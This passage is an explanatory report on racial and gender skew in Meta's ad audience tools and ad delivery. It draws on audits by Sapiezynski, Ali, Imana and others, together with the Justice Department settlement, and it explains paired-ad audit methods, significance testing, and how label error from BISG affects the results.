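2. Target the Lookalike audience. The estimate is 397,000.
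3. Target the Lookalike audience again but exclude the white reference list. The estimate falls to 360,000.

The exclusion removed 37,000 people, so about 46% of the 81,000 white voters Facebook could reach were in the Lookalike audience. The researchers repeated the third step with the Black reference list for comparison, and used the same procedure for registered Democrats and Republicans. The last column of the table below is the overlap with the source list's own group divided by the overlap with the other group.

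| Source list | Tool | Overlap with own group | Overlap with other group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% | 3.8 |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% | 5.1 |
| White voters | Lookalike | 42.0% | 16.9% | 2.5 |
| White voters | Special Ad | 35.8% | 10.4% | 3.4 |
| Democrats | Lookalike | 51.6% | 31.8% | 1.6 |
| Democrats | Special Ad | 42.2% | 25.8% | 1.6 |
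| Republicans | Lookalike | 50.0% | 28.1% | 1.8 |
| Republicans | Special Ad | 47.0% | 25.0% | 1.9 |

A random 1% of American users would include about 1% of any of these groups. All the overlaps are much higher, probably because the source lists came entirely from North Carolina and both tools could use a person's region.

The new tool produced more racial skew than the old one, as measured by the ratios. With the Black source list, for example, a known Black voter was 3.8 times as likely as a known white voter to be in the old tool's Lookalike audience, and 5.1 times as likely to be in the new tool's Special Ad audience. Because a single comparison could depend on which voters happened to be on the list, the researchers repeated the race test with 20 random lists. They found no statistically significant difference between the tools for white source lists, but the new tool's audiences were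 slightly and significantly more skewed for Black source lists.

The barred fields did not include race, because Facebook's profiles had no field for it. If the tool could no longer match people by age or gender, it may have given more weight to its other data, including data correlated with race. That could explain why the increase occurred even though the new tool had less information. The audit could not test this explanation.

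Political views were on the barred list, and removing them made little difference to the ratios for Democrats and Republicans.

All these results cover only the people the researchers could identify. In the three-step example, known white voters were 37,000 of the 397,000 people in the estimate, or about 9%. Most people in the new audiences were on neither reference list. They may have lived in other states or belonged to groups the researchers left out, such as Hispanic and multiracial voters. Sapiezynski and colleagues therefore call the race results suggestive rather than conclusive.

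### Did the tool reconstruct gender?

Inputs that predict similarity in their own right could also have skewed the audiences, but the voter lists largely rule out that explanation for the gender skew. The researchers chose the women on the all-women list at random from the women in New York's voter records, so following a particular page could not make a woman more likely to be on the list. The page could help distinguish the all-women list from the all-men list only because women and men followed it at different rates, which made it purely a stand-in for gender, as in the earlier worked example.

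The result for the employee list is harder to interpret. Facebook's employees probably share professions, fields of study and interests that set them apart from other people of the same gender. The tool could legitimately use these to find similar people, many of whom would be men. The 88% figure may therefore be partly due to inputs that predict similarity in their own right.

Delivery is also an unlikely explanation for the gender results. The delivery system may still have used gender in 2019, but the ad was the same each time. If the new tool had produced similar audiences from the all-women and all-men lists, there would be no obvious reason for the ad to reach 91% women in one case and over 95% men in the other. The race test involved no delivery, so delivery could not have affected its results.

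The researchers could not see inside the model, so they don't know whether some part of it represented gender or whether many small correlations added up to the same result. ProPublica cites Alan Mislove, one of the researchers, for the view that the algorithm "appears to rely on" characteristics that correlate with age or gender. Either mechanism would produce the same predictions because of the averaging identity.

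Sapiezynski and colleagues also had no way to check that Facebook had removed the fields, but they say they do not believe the company implemented the tool incorrectly or broke the agreement. They regard the skew as a natural result of how such systems work. They suggest that a suitable interim measure might be to withdraw both tools for housing, job and credit ads and to stop optimizing the delivery of those ads.

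Facebook may have expected this result. In 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Facebook employees had acknowledged in 2018, before the settlement, that removing protected characteristics from the inputs would not be enough. The department's case settled without a ruling on that allegation, and Meta denied any wrongdoing.

### The withdrawal of the tool

The complaint cited the audit's results for the all-men list as evidence that the new tool still selected people partly by sex. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta had to stop delivering housing ads through Special Ad Audiences by the end of 2022 and could not go back to Lookalike Audiences for those ads.

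The agreement covered only housing, but Meta also chose to withdraw the tool for job and credit ads. In a notice for developers, *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers*, Cormican (2022) described the tool as "an early way to address concerns" in a field that was still changing. Advertisers could not create new Special Ad Audiences in Meta's main ad-buying tool after August 25, 2022. On October 12, Meta began pausing the remaining ads that used them, and advertisers could restart those ads only after removing the audiences.

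As of May 2026, according to Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, advertisers still could not use Lookalike Audiences for housing, job or financial ads aimed at people in the United States, Canada or Europe. Meta had extended its US rules for credit ads to financial products and services in general in January 2025. The 2022 agreement, which had required the ban for housing ads, was due to expire in June 2026.

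The trucking company can still upload its list of drivers as a Custom Audience and advertise to them, provided that Meta accepts the list for job ads. It can also let Meta expand the audience beyond the list, or use Advantage+ Audience, which automatically looks for suitable people and can treat many of the advertiser's choices as suggestions. Both options, like the old tool, leave much of the selection to Meta. The 2019 agreement named the profile fields that the Lookalike tool could and could not use, but Meta doesn't name them for the automated options in its rules for these ads.

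## How delivery skews an audience chosen neutrally

Even if the trucking company used no audience tools and made its ad available to every adult in Ohio, the people who saw it might still be mostly men, because the platform selects only a small share of those adults to see it. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, name three main causes of skewed delivery: competition that makes some groups more expensive to reach, the platform's predictions about who will find an ad relevant, and real differences in how often groups respond.

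Much of the early evidence comes from Ali and colleagues, who spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads and published their results in April 2019. Their experiments measured how Facebook delivered ads at the time when the ads did not target anyone by gender or race. They do not test the settlement, which was weeks old when the results were published and whose main deadlines had not arrived.

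In each experiment, the researchers ran several ads at the same time and varied one thing between them, such as the budget or the image. They needed these comparisons because an uneven audience can have causes other than delivery. For example, Imana and colleagues later uploaded lists with equal numbers of Black and white people, but 57% of the accounts Meta matched to the lists belonged to white people. Their ads, which ran under the corrective system Meta had since introduced, reached an audience that was 58% white, almost exactly what the matching would predict.

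### Competition for the same people

Other advertisers' bids can skew an audience even if the platform makes the same prediction for everyone. Suppose the trucking company's ad has a total value of 0.22 in every auction, while the best competing ad is typically worth 0.25 when the user is a woman and 0.20 when the user is a man. The trucking ad then usually wins the auctions for men and loses those for women. If the company had a larger budget, the platform could raise the ad's bid until its total value exceeded 0.25, and women would start to see it too.

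Ali and colleagues tested this by running one ad with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people it reached at very low budgets, but less than 45% at high budgets. The pattern held whether the ad was open to all US users or only to people whose phone numbers the researchers had generated at random. Women made up about 54% of Facebook's US users, according to figures in *Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019), so the larger budgets brought the audience close to the make-up of the site.

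The experiment may not completely isolate the effect of price. Facebook was optimizing these ads for clicks, so a small budget would also have gone first to the people with the highest predicted chance of clicking.

Lambrecht and Tucker had proposed the price explanation to account for a puzzle in their own data. They ran a Facebook ad in 191 countries for a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and math (STEM). The ad read "Information about STEM careers" and could be shown to any man or woman aged 18 or over. The website offered at most 20 cents per click at first, and later up to 60 cents in 29 mostly wealthy countries where the ad was reaching too few people.

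Facebook showed the ad 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women, a difference of 28%. But the women who saw it were more likely to click:

| Age | Additional impressions for men | Men's click rate | Women's click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 15% | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| 25–34 | 34% | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| 35–44 | 45% | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| 45–54 | 37% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 55–64 | 19% | 0.15% | 0.21% |
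| 65 and over | 25% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

The website paid almost the same price for a click from a man as for a click from a woman, about 12 cents, but this doesn't rule out the price explanation. Its maximum bid was the same for both, so it could have lost auctions for women who were more expensive to reach, and the average price excludes lost auctions. The researchers therefore collected the bids that Facebook recommended to advertisers for each group. These averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women. The difference was clearest between the ages of 25 and 44.

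Data from an online retailer suggest why advertisers might pay more to reach women. Women who clicked on the retailer's ads were more likely than men who clicked to put a product in their shopping cart. An advertiser selling picture frames and coat racks can therefore make a STEM ad's audience more male by bidding more to reach women, without having any view about who should hear about STEM careers.

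Lambrecht and Tucker also looked for signs that the algorithm had learned local prejudice. The gap in the number of people reached was no larger in countries where women had less education, lower employment or fewer legal protections. When they counted impressions instead, two of their five comparisons were statistically significant, but in opposite directions. The gap was larger in countries where more women worked and smaller where more women had a secondary education.

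Lambrecht and Tucker conclude from the click rates that the algorithm cannot have been responding to a lack of interest among women, but the click rates are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If an ad needs a higher score to be shown to a woman than to a man, it will be shown mostly to women who the model predicts are unusually likely to click. The women who see the ad will then click more often than the men who see it, even if women in general are no more interested. The data fit the price explanation well, but we can't tell from them how women who never saw the ad would have responded. Lambrecht and Tucker describe their evidence on other advertisers' bids as suggestive, because they could not observe the auctions.

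Similar ads on three other platforms also reached more men. On Instagram, which uses much of the same advertising system as Facebook, women received about one in seven impressions. Men clicked about twice as often as women, and a click from a man cost 95 cents compared with $1.74 for a woman, so price and predicted clicks both favored showing the ad to men. On Google's network of websites, women clicked more often than men at nearly the same cost per click, but received 36% of the impressions, while men received 51% and the rest went to people whose gender Google did not know. That ad targeted keywords such as "science jobs", so men may have visited more of the pages where it could appear.

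### Predictions made from an image

The second cause, predicted relevance, depends partly on the ad's content. Ali and colleagues compared an ad for bodybuilding with one for cosmetics, giving both the same budget and making both available to adults of any gender.

The researchers built up the ads one part at a time. With only a link and a blank image, the bodybuilding ad reached 48% men and the cosmetics ad 40%. Adding a headline and text made little difference. After they added a picture, the bodybuilding ad reached more than 75% men on average, and above 80% in some cases, while the cosmetics ad reached more than 90% women.

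These skews were present from the start of each ad's run, before many people could have clicked. In another test, the researchers let both ads run for six and a half hours and then swapped their pictures. Within an hour, the skews had almost completely reversed. Men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly, so the model was probably not reacting to users' behavior.

To check whether software was classifying the pictures, the researchers made some of them 98% transparent. Facebook users would see a white square, but the file still contained the image data. The researchers could not use full transparency because Facebook would have rejected the files as duplicates. They ran visible and transparent versions of five pictures that would stereotypically interest men and five that would stereotypically interest women, alongside five truly blank images.

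When the ads were open to all US users, those with the "male" pictures reached about 60% men and those with the "female" pictures about 45% men. The transparent versions reached nearly the same audiences as the visible ones. Users could not have been responding to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook was almost certainly classifying the images automatically and using the results to choose who saw the ads.

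### Jobs and housing

Ali and colleagues used the same system to advertise eleven occupations, with five photographs for each and links to real job listings. The ads ran for 24 hours with identical targeting and budgets. The audience was 90% men and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% women for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs. The audience for janitor jobs was more than 65% women and more than 75% Black. The researchers estimated race from the regions where people saw the ads.

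All the job ads faced the same competitors for the same people, so Ali and colleagues attribute the differences in audience to the ads' content and not to competition alone. However, an ad that the model expects to be popular with everybody can outbid rivals for users who are expensive to reach, while a less popular ad gets only the cheaper ones. Two ads could then have somewhat different audiences even if neither prediction depended on gender. But this could not easily send one ad to 90% men and another to 85% women, so the model must have expected different people to respond to each ad.

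Housing ads produced racial skew but little gender skew. The audience for an ad for luxury rentals was about 73% Black, compared with 51% for an ad for cheap houses to buy. A generic ad linking to Google, run at the same time as a baseline, reached about the same share of Black users as the luxury rental ad. The ad for cheap houses was therefore the unusual one, with a larger share of white users than the other two.

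Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated part of the job experiment in late 2019, after Facebook had removed advertisers' demographic targeting options. They used a Special Ad Audience based on random Americans, which they expected to be roughly balanced by gender and age. An ad for supermarket jobs reached an audience that was 72% women, mostly aged 35 and over. An ad for jobs in artificial intelligence reached an audience that was 66% men and almost entirely under 35. Delivery could therefore still produce a large skew, but we cannot tell from these figures whether the settlement had changed its size, because the ads and audiences differed from those in the earlier study.

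### The person in the picture

Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, tested whether the apparent race, gender and age of the person pictured in a job ad affect who sees it. They bought 100 stock photographs, balanced across the three traits, and put each one in an ad for a guide to careers in project management, keeping the text and link the same.

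Ads with pictures of Black people reached an audience that was 73.8% Black, while ads with pictures of white people reached one that was 56.3% Black. The lists that the researchers uploaded were half Black and half white, so both audiences had a larger Black share than the lists, but the comparison between the pictures doesn't depend on that. Pictures of older people tended to reach older users, and pictures of children reached more women than pictures of adults did.

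People did not always get ads showing somebody like themselves. Pictures of women in general did not reach more women than pictures of men did. Men made up 57% of the audience for pictures of teenage girls, and men over 55 received a disproportionate number of ads showing younger women.

Photographs also differ in lighting, clothing and expression. To control for this, Kaplan and colleagues used an image-generating neural network to make versions of the same artificial face that differed in apparent race, gender or age. The control was imperfect, since changing a face from male to female also tended to give it a bigger smile. But the racial result was at least as strong as with photographs. Ads showing artificial Black adults reached an audience that was 81% Black on average, compared with 50% for ads showing artificial white adults.

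In May 2022, the researchers placed these faces in ads for the eleven occupations from the earlier study and labeled them as employment ads, so the post-settlement rules applied. An ad for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 55% Black when it showed a Black man's face and 28% Black when it showed a white man's face. Across all the jobs, showing a Black woman instead of a white woman raised the Black share of the audience by 14 percentage points, and the effect for pictures of men was smaller but significant. The pictured person's gender had no significant effect on the gender of the audience, although the type of job still did.

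An employer that wants to recruit more Black workers might welcome this result. But the employer might also choose a photograph of a white employee without realizing that fewer Black people will see the ad as a result of that choice.

### When groups really do respond differently

Accurate predictions can still produce a skewed audience. Suppose that 3% of men and 1% of women would click on the trucking ad, and that the company can afford 5,000 views. If all the views go to men, the company gets 150 clicks. If half go to women, it gets 100. A system that maximizes clicks will therefore show the ad only to men, and a rule requiring an even split would reduce the company's clicks by a third. Corpus and Koenecke cite earlier research that makes the same point: equal delivery reduces performance when groups respond at different rates, even if the predictions are perfect.

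Facebook defends its delivery system on the grounds of relevance. It told advertisers that it tries to show people the ads that are "most pertinent to them", and that more relevant ads cost less to deliver. Users presumably prefer ads that interest them, and predictions of relevance can filter out spam. One experiment by Ali and colleagues supports this defense. They advertised lists of the year's best albums to an audience of Black and white users. The users reached were 45% white for the general list, 80% white for the country music list and 13% white for the hip-hop list. If musical tastes differ in this way, the system may have done what listeners and advertisers wanted.

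The evidence is weaker for other ads. Facebook began to skew the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads before it had many responses to them, so the skew depended on what the model had learned from earlier ads. The model's prediction could have been accurate, a stereotype or some of each. It is hard to tell from the clicks, because they come only from people the system chose to show the ads to. In the STEM campaign, women who saw the ad clicked more than men who saw it, but fewer women saw it. An advertiser who wanted women to know about STEM careers got cheaper views but not the audience it had asked for.

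A click is also an imperfect measure of what users and advertisers want. Older men may click more on pictures of teenage girls, but this has little to do with project management. Kaplan and colleagues cite press reports of scammers who rely on delivery algorithms to find the people most likely to fall for their ads. An employer usually wants good applicants, and the people most likely to click may not be the best at the job.

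Users have little opportunity to correct a wrong prediction. As Ali and colleagues point out, someone who wants to see ads meant for another group can buy a magazine that group reads. On Facebook, if the model predicts that a woman isn't interested in lumber work, she will not see the job ad and has no way of knowing it exists. The employer may not know that the ad isn't reaching women like her unless it checks its audience reports.

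More recently, Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state government that was using a different platform, Google Search, to advertise a website with information about taxes, grants and other support for people starting businesses. Women were underrepresented among the state's business owners, and the agency wanted its ads to reach men and women equally. Between April and November 2024, Google repeatedly showed the ads more often to users it labeled male. Some of this skew could reflect who was searching for the relevant terms, because the agency's baseline was the state's population and not the people making those searches.

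The researchers then divided the budget among several campaigns targeted by Google's gender labels. They designed the split so that it still included people whose gender Google did not know, a group that advertisers cannot target directly. This reduced the skew, at some additional cost. Lambrecht and Tucker had tried to run separate campaigns for men and women with their STEM ad on Facebook, but Facebook rejected the ads because its rules did not allow employment advertisers to exclude either gender. A rule against excluding women can therefore also prevent an employer from buying extra views to reach them.

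### Which of these skews involve reconstruction

Prices can skew an ad's audience even when no model reconstructs gender from proxies. In the example with values of 0.25 and 0.20, the trucking ad's model makes the same prediction for everyone, so removing gender from its inputs would change nothing. The competing ads might still depend on gender. For example, a clothing shop could have asked to reach only women, which the rules for ordinary products allow, or its ad's model could have used gender or a proxy for it. Reconstruction may therefore contribute to the prices, but the remedy would have to cover clothing ads as well as job ads.

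Content effects require the model to distinguish between users, but it may not have had to infer gender from other data, because the 2019 settlement did not bar delivery models from using gender directly. In its 2022 complaint, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Facebook required people to state their sex or preferred pronouns to open an account and used this information in its ad delivery system. According to the complaint, Facebook designed its algorithms to base an ad's relevance partly on a protected trait when that trait helped predict engagement with the ad.

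The department described the data given to these algorithms as "containing, encoding, or reflecting" protected characteristics. This wording covers both the traits themselves and proxies for them, and the case settled before a court could determine which the models had used. The lumber ads that reached 90% men are therefore good evidence that delivery can skew an audience the advertiser chose neutrally, but little evidence that a model can infer gender from other data once gender is removed.

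Race is a more likely case of reconstruction, because Facebook's profiles had no field for it. But some of the proxies were so direct that a model would need to infer very little. The complaint lists Facebook's own "multicultural affinity" labels, such as "African American (US)", and groups with names like "Single Black Mothers". It alleges that Facebook used group memberships in delivery, and that the skin colors users chose for their avatars became part of Facebook's data about them. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the case, *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* (2022), names race among the traits on which the delivery algorithms allegedly relied.

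Someone who follows hip-hop musicians is more likely to want a list of hip-hop albums, whatever their race, so a model can predict the click directly from musical taste. But the ads with different faces had the same text and link, so an interest in project management could not explain why a Black face reached more Black users than a white one. The inputs that distinguished the two audiences probably stood in for race, at least in part. They could also have included each user's past responses to ads showing Black or white people, which would predict a click directly.

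The artificial-face experiment comes closest of the delivery studies to showing reconstruction, but the voter-list tests of the Lookalike tool are stronger evidence because researchers could compare versions of the tool with and without the demographic fields. A similar test of delivery would compare the same ads run before and after Meta removed demographic features from its delivery models, a change it described in 2023. Ali, Sapiezynski, Kaplan and their colleagues had finished their experiments by then.

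## How outsiders audit a delivery system

In 2019, the US housing department accused Facebook's ad system of enabling discrimination. According to Ali and colleagues, Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" of its delivery system's role. Such evidence was hard to get because outsiders cannot see Facebook's predictions or auctions. But anyone can buy an ad and read the platform's report on who received it. Researchers have used these reports to develop the paired-ad audit, in which they run two ads that differ in only one respect and compare their audiences.

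### The procedure

Suppose an auditor suspects that Facebook steers trucking jobs toward men. She could pair the Ohio trucking company's ad with an ad for school bus drivers and proceed as follows:

1. Build one audience for both ads, usually by uploading a list with equal numbers of men and women.
2. Start both ads at the same time, with the same budget, objective and duration.
3. Collect the platform's breakdown of the people each ad reached.
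4. Compare men's share of the two audiences.

Anything that affects both ads equally cancels out when they are compared. If more men than women are online that day, or if shops are bidding up the price of showing ads to women, both ads will reach more men than the list would suggest, but the difference between the ads should stay about the same.

However, a paired test also misses any skew that the two ads share. If both driving ads reached 80% men from an evenly divided list, the audit would show no difference between them, even though few women had heard about either job.

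### Testing the difference

Suppose each ad reaches 1,500 people. Men make up 60% of the audience for the trucking ad (900 people) and 52% for the bus ad (780). Chance alone would produce some difference, so the auditor compares the gap with the size of a typical chance difference:

Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are men's shares of the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people reached, and p is men's share of the combined audience (1,680 of 3,000, or 56%). The denominator, called the standard error, is about 1.8 percentage points. Dividing the 8-point gap by the standard error gives a Z of about 4.4.

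If the platform delivered both ads the same way, Z would be more than 1.96 from zero in about 5% of tests, and more than 4.4 from zero in about one test in 100,000. Auditors usually treat 1.96 as the threshold for a statistically significant difference, or 1.64 if they predicted the direction of the gap in advance.

The test can detect smaller gaps when the ads reach more people. A gap of about 3.6 points passes the 1.96 threshold when each ad reaches 1,500 people, but the gap has to be about 7.5 points when each ad reaches 340.

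### Inferring race from location

Facebook reports where an ad's viewers are but not their race, so Ali and colleagues used North Carolina's voter files to infer race from location. They divided the state's most populated media markets into two sets, then selected 400,000 white voters from Raleigh–Durham and Wilmington and 400,000 Black voters from Charlotte, Greensboro and two other markets. They uploaded all of these voters as a single audience. They then counted viewers Facebook reported in the first set of markets as white and those in the second set as Black.

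With this method, a regional preference could look like a racial one. Suppose one of the two ads is for a company better known in Charlotte. That ad would reach more people there, and the researchers would count them all as Black. They therefore built a second audience with Black voters from the Raleigh set and white voters from the Charlotte set. If race accounts for a gap of 8 points and location for another 5, the gap would be 13 points in the first audience and 3 in the second, and averaging them gives the 8 points due to race.

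Location can have a large effect on the measured racial makeup of an ad's audience. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) sometimes used Florida and North Carolina in place of the two sets of markets. In one case, about 52% of the people who saw a college's ad were Black with the first assignment and 70% with the reverse. They suspected that people in the two states use the platform differently. Each percentage is useful mainly in comparison with the result for the second ad in the pair.

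About 10% of deliveries in the study by Ali and colleagues went to people outside the chosen markets, perhaps because they were traveling or had moved. The researchers could not infer these people's race, so they excluded them. Someone who had moved from Raleigh to Charlotte would have been harder to spot and would have been counted in the wrong group.

### What wrong labels do to the result

Such mistakes can make the gap between two ads look smaller than it is. Suppose the auditor of the driving ads has to infer gender, and her labels are right for 90% of men and 90% of women. Of the 900 men who saw the trucking ad, she labels 810 as men. She also labels 60 of the 600 women as men, so she counts 870 men, or 58% of the audience. The same calculation for the bus ad gives 51.6%, so she measures a gap of 6.4 points when the true gap is 8.

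In general, labels that are equally accurate for both groups multiply the gap by (2 × accuracy − 1):

| Accuracy of labels | Men, trucking ad | Men, bus ad | Measured gap | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 8.0 points | 4.4 |
| 90% | 58.0% | 51.6% | 6.4 points | 3.5 |
| 80% | 56.0% | 51.2% | 4.8 points | 2.6 |
| 70% | 54.0% | 50.8% | 3.2 points | 1.8 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 points | 0 |

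If the demographic labels were 70% accurate, the auditor would no longer find a significant difference at the 1.96 threshold, even though the platform's behavior had not changed. Corpus and Koenecke cite earlier research in which labels sold by data brokers were less accurate than a coin flip.

Label error matters most for race, because only a few US states publish voter files that include it. Elsewhere, auditors often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's race from their surname and address. Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are white. One of them lives in a neighborhood that is home to four of every 10,000 Black Americans and one of every 10,000 white Americans. BISG multiplies the surname and neighborhood figures for each race, giving 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for Black and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for white. The estimated probability that this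 person is Black is 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.7), or 63%. An auditor who needs a single label for each person would probably choose "Black" and accept a 37% chance of being wrong.

In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) checked BISG against the self-reported race of 100,000 North Carolina voters. They assigned a racial label when BISG's estimated probability for that race passed 50%, the threshold Meta uses in its own corrective system. Just over half of the people labeled Black were not Black, and about 18% of those labeled white were not white. BISG's estimated probabilities must therefore have been too high for many of the people it labeled Black.

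A calculation in the paper shows how such errors could affect an audit. The auditor uploads a list of 30,000 people, half labeled Black and half labeled white, but only about a third are actually Black. The platform shows the first ad to Black users 13% less often than it would without skew and to everyone else 13% more often, and it delivers the second ad evenly. With correct labels, Black people would make up 43% of the first ad's audience and 50% of the second's, and Z would be 4.07. With the BISG labels, the shares are 48% and 50% and Z is 1.39, so the auditor misses the skew.

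Raising the threshold reduces mislabeling. When Imana and colleagues required a probability of 70%, the proportion of people labeled Black who were white fell from 47% to 38%. But a higher threshold excludes people whose names and addresses are less distinctive, so the auditor must start with a longer list.

The paper also proves that, under its assumptions, label errors can hide a skew or make it look smaller but cannot create one. The errors affect both ads equally, so if the platform treats the ads alike, the measured gap is still zero on average. A significant result is therefore trustworthy even when the labels are poor, but a null result could mean either that there is no skew or that the labels are too inaccurate to show it. One assumption is that delivery depends on people's true race and not on the labeling errors. If a platform relied heavily on where users live, it might treat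 a white person in a mostly Black neighborhood much like their neighbors. BISG would tend to mislabel that person as Black, and the measured gap could be larger than the paper's model predicts.

Imana and colleagues propose a correction in which the auditor first estimates the error rates from people whose race is known. The auditor then calculates the delivery rate and skew that would have produced the platform's figures, and uses them to estimate how many Black and white people actually saw each ad. In their example, the correction raises Z from 1.39 to 3.73.

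The correction is useful for estimating the size of a skew, but the increase in Z is less convincing. In the driving example, an auditor who knows that her labels are 90% accurate can divide the measured gap of 6.4 points by 0.8 to recover the true gap of 8 points. Dividing by 0.8 also enlarges the chance error in her measurement by the same factor, so Z should stay at 3.5. The paper's test treats the corrected counts as if the platform had reported them, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. Imana and colleagues tested the correction only on simulated ads and left uncertainty about the error rates to future work.

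### Different jobs, different applicants

An audit can accurately measure a gap in who sees an ad without settling how to interpret it. The NGO Global Witness posted ads for real jobs in the United Kingdom and let Facebook choose who saw them. Men made up 96% of the people shown an ad for mechanics and 75% of those shown an ad for pilots. Women made up 95% of those shown an ad for nursery nurses and 77% of those shown an ad for psychologists.

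The mix of people online and the price of reaching them probably do not explain differences this large. But Global Witness chose jobs historically associated with one gender, and the four jobs require very different training. If most qualified nursery nurses are women, a system that looked only for qualified applicants would also show that ad mostly to women. Men and women may also differ in how much they want these jobs. The test does not separate the effects of qualifications or interest from those of stereotypes in Facebook's model.

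A Facebook spokesperson replied that the system uses various kinds of information to show people the ads "they will be most interested in", and that the company was reviewing the findings. Facebook was also considering whether to extend its limits on targeting job, housing and credit ads beyond the United States and Canada. Those limits would not have changed these results, because Global Witness had not targeted the ads by gender.

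Global Witness tested targeting separately. It submitted job ads that excluded women or people over 55, and Facebook approved them after asking the advertiser only to confirm that it was following Facebook's non-discrimination policy. Global Witness withdrew the ads before anyone saw them.

### Similar jobs, different workforces

One way to deal with the question of qualifications is to pair two jobs that the same people could do. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, looked for employers that were hiring for similar work but had different proportions of men and women on their staff:

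| Job | Employer with more men | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's: 98% of drivers are men | Instacart: over half of drivers are women |
| Software engineer | Nvidia: 19% of employees are women | Netflix: 35% of technical staff are women |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive: women fill 17.9% of such jobs at car dealers | Reeds Jewelers: women fill 62% of such jobs at jewelry stores |

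A person who can deliver pizzas can probably also deliver groceries. So if men make up a larger share of a platform's audience for the Domino's job ad than for the Instacart one, qualifications are unlikely to be the reason. A model trained on past behavior could still have learned that men tend to respond to one employer and women to the other.

The researchers ran the ads on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, spending up to $50 per ad. They used neutral text and pictures, such as company logos, and repeated each comparison with three different lists of North Carolina voters. Facebook reported the gender of each ad's audience. LinkedIn did not, so the researchers applied the location method to gender. They took men from half of the state's counties and women from the other half, and swapped the halves for some of the lists.

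On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant gap in the expected direction. For example, the Domino's ad reached a larger share of men than the Instacart ad each time. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons showed no significant gap. The ninth, for sales jobs, showed a gap just over the threshold for significance, which Imana and colleagues describe as opposite to the direction they expected.

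The Facebook result is good evidence against the claim that delivery simply reflects qualifications, but weaker evidence against the claim that it reflects interest, especially for the sales jobs. Women may be more interested than men in selling jewelry and less interested in selling cars, even if they are equally qualified for both. The software jobs are a better test because the work is similar and the companies differ less obviously in their appeal, although users may still feel differently about Netflix and Nvidia. The evidence about existing workforces also varies in quality. The figure for Domino's, for instance, comes from a British pay-gap report, while the ads were for jobs in North Carolina.

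The LinkedIn result does not rule out skewed delivery. In one comparison of driver ads, the researchers could infer gender for 474 impressions of the Domino's ad and 426 of the Instacart ad. Women accounted for 49.2% of the Domino's impressions and 54.5% of the Instacart impressions, a gap of 5.3 points in the expected direction. With so few impressions, the gap had to be at least about 6.5 points to be statistically significant.

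LinkedIn's labels were probably less accurate too. The platform did not report an impression's county if two or fewer people there had seen the ad, so the researchers could not assign a gender to between 31% and 44% of impressions. They had also uploaded only first and last names to LinkedIn. If it matched a name to someone else in a county from the other half, the method would assign that person the wrong gender. The LinkedIn data are therefore evidence against a skew as large as Facebook's, which produced Z values of 11 or more for the sales jobs, but the audit could have missed a moderate skew.

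### What the advertiser asked for

The first set of job ads used the "conversion" objective, under which the platform looks for people likely to act on the ad, for example by applying. Facebook could have argued that the advertiser had asked for the skew by choosing this objective, so the researchers reran the Facebook ads with the "reach" objective, under which the platform tries to show the ad to as many people in the audience as possible.

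The gaps shrank but did not disappear. All three comparisons were still significant for software engineers, as were two of the three for drivers and sales associates. The advertiser's choice of objective thus seems to have contributed to the skew, but Facebook's delivery system produced some of it even when the advertiser didn't ask for people likely to apply.

This matters for interpreting other audits because many auditors pay for responses. Ali and colleagues optimized most of their ads for clicks, and the college study used an objective meant to bring visitors to a website. An employer who pays only for views might get a less skewed audience than these studies suggest. But many real employers probably pay for clicks or applications, so the audited setup is not unusual.

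### Colleges with different students

Imana and colleagues later applied the same idea to race and education. In the United States, 25% of students at for-profit colleges are Black, compared with 14% at public colleges. For-profit colleges have been accused of disproportionately targeting racial minorities, and research has linked them to higher loan default rates and lower earnings. An ad system that learned from past recruitment could therefore keep directing Black users toward colleges that may serve them worse.

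The researchers chose three pairs of colleges. All six offered online degrees and admitted around half or more of their applicants:

| For-profit college | Black students | Public college | Black students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer University | 79% | Colorado State University | 7% |
| American InterContinental University | 29% | Fort Hays State University | 2% |
| Monroe College | 42% | Arizona State University | 7% |

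The ads ran on Meta's platform between April 2023 and April 2024. Each had a $50 budget, ran for 24 hours and could reach 15,000 Black and 15,000 white North Carolina voters. The first ads showed a campus or a logo, and their headlines differed only in the college's name. The researchers ran each pair twice, swapping which race was assigned to which region the second time, for a total of six tests.

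In all six tests, the for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users than the public college's ad. Five of the differences were significant. The exception was one of the two tests for American InterContinental and Fort Hays State, the pair whose student bodies differed least.

Running several tests increases the risk of a false alarm. Six independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 26% of the time. The researchers used Holm's method, which sets a stricter threshold for the strongest result and relaxes it for each one after that. The same five differences remained significant.

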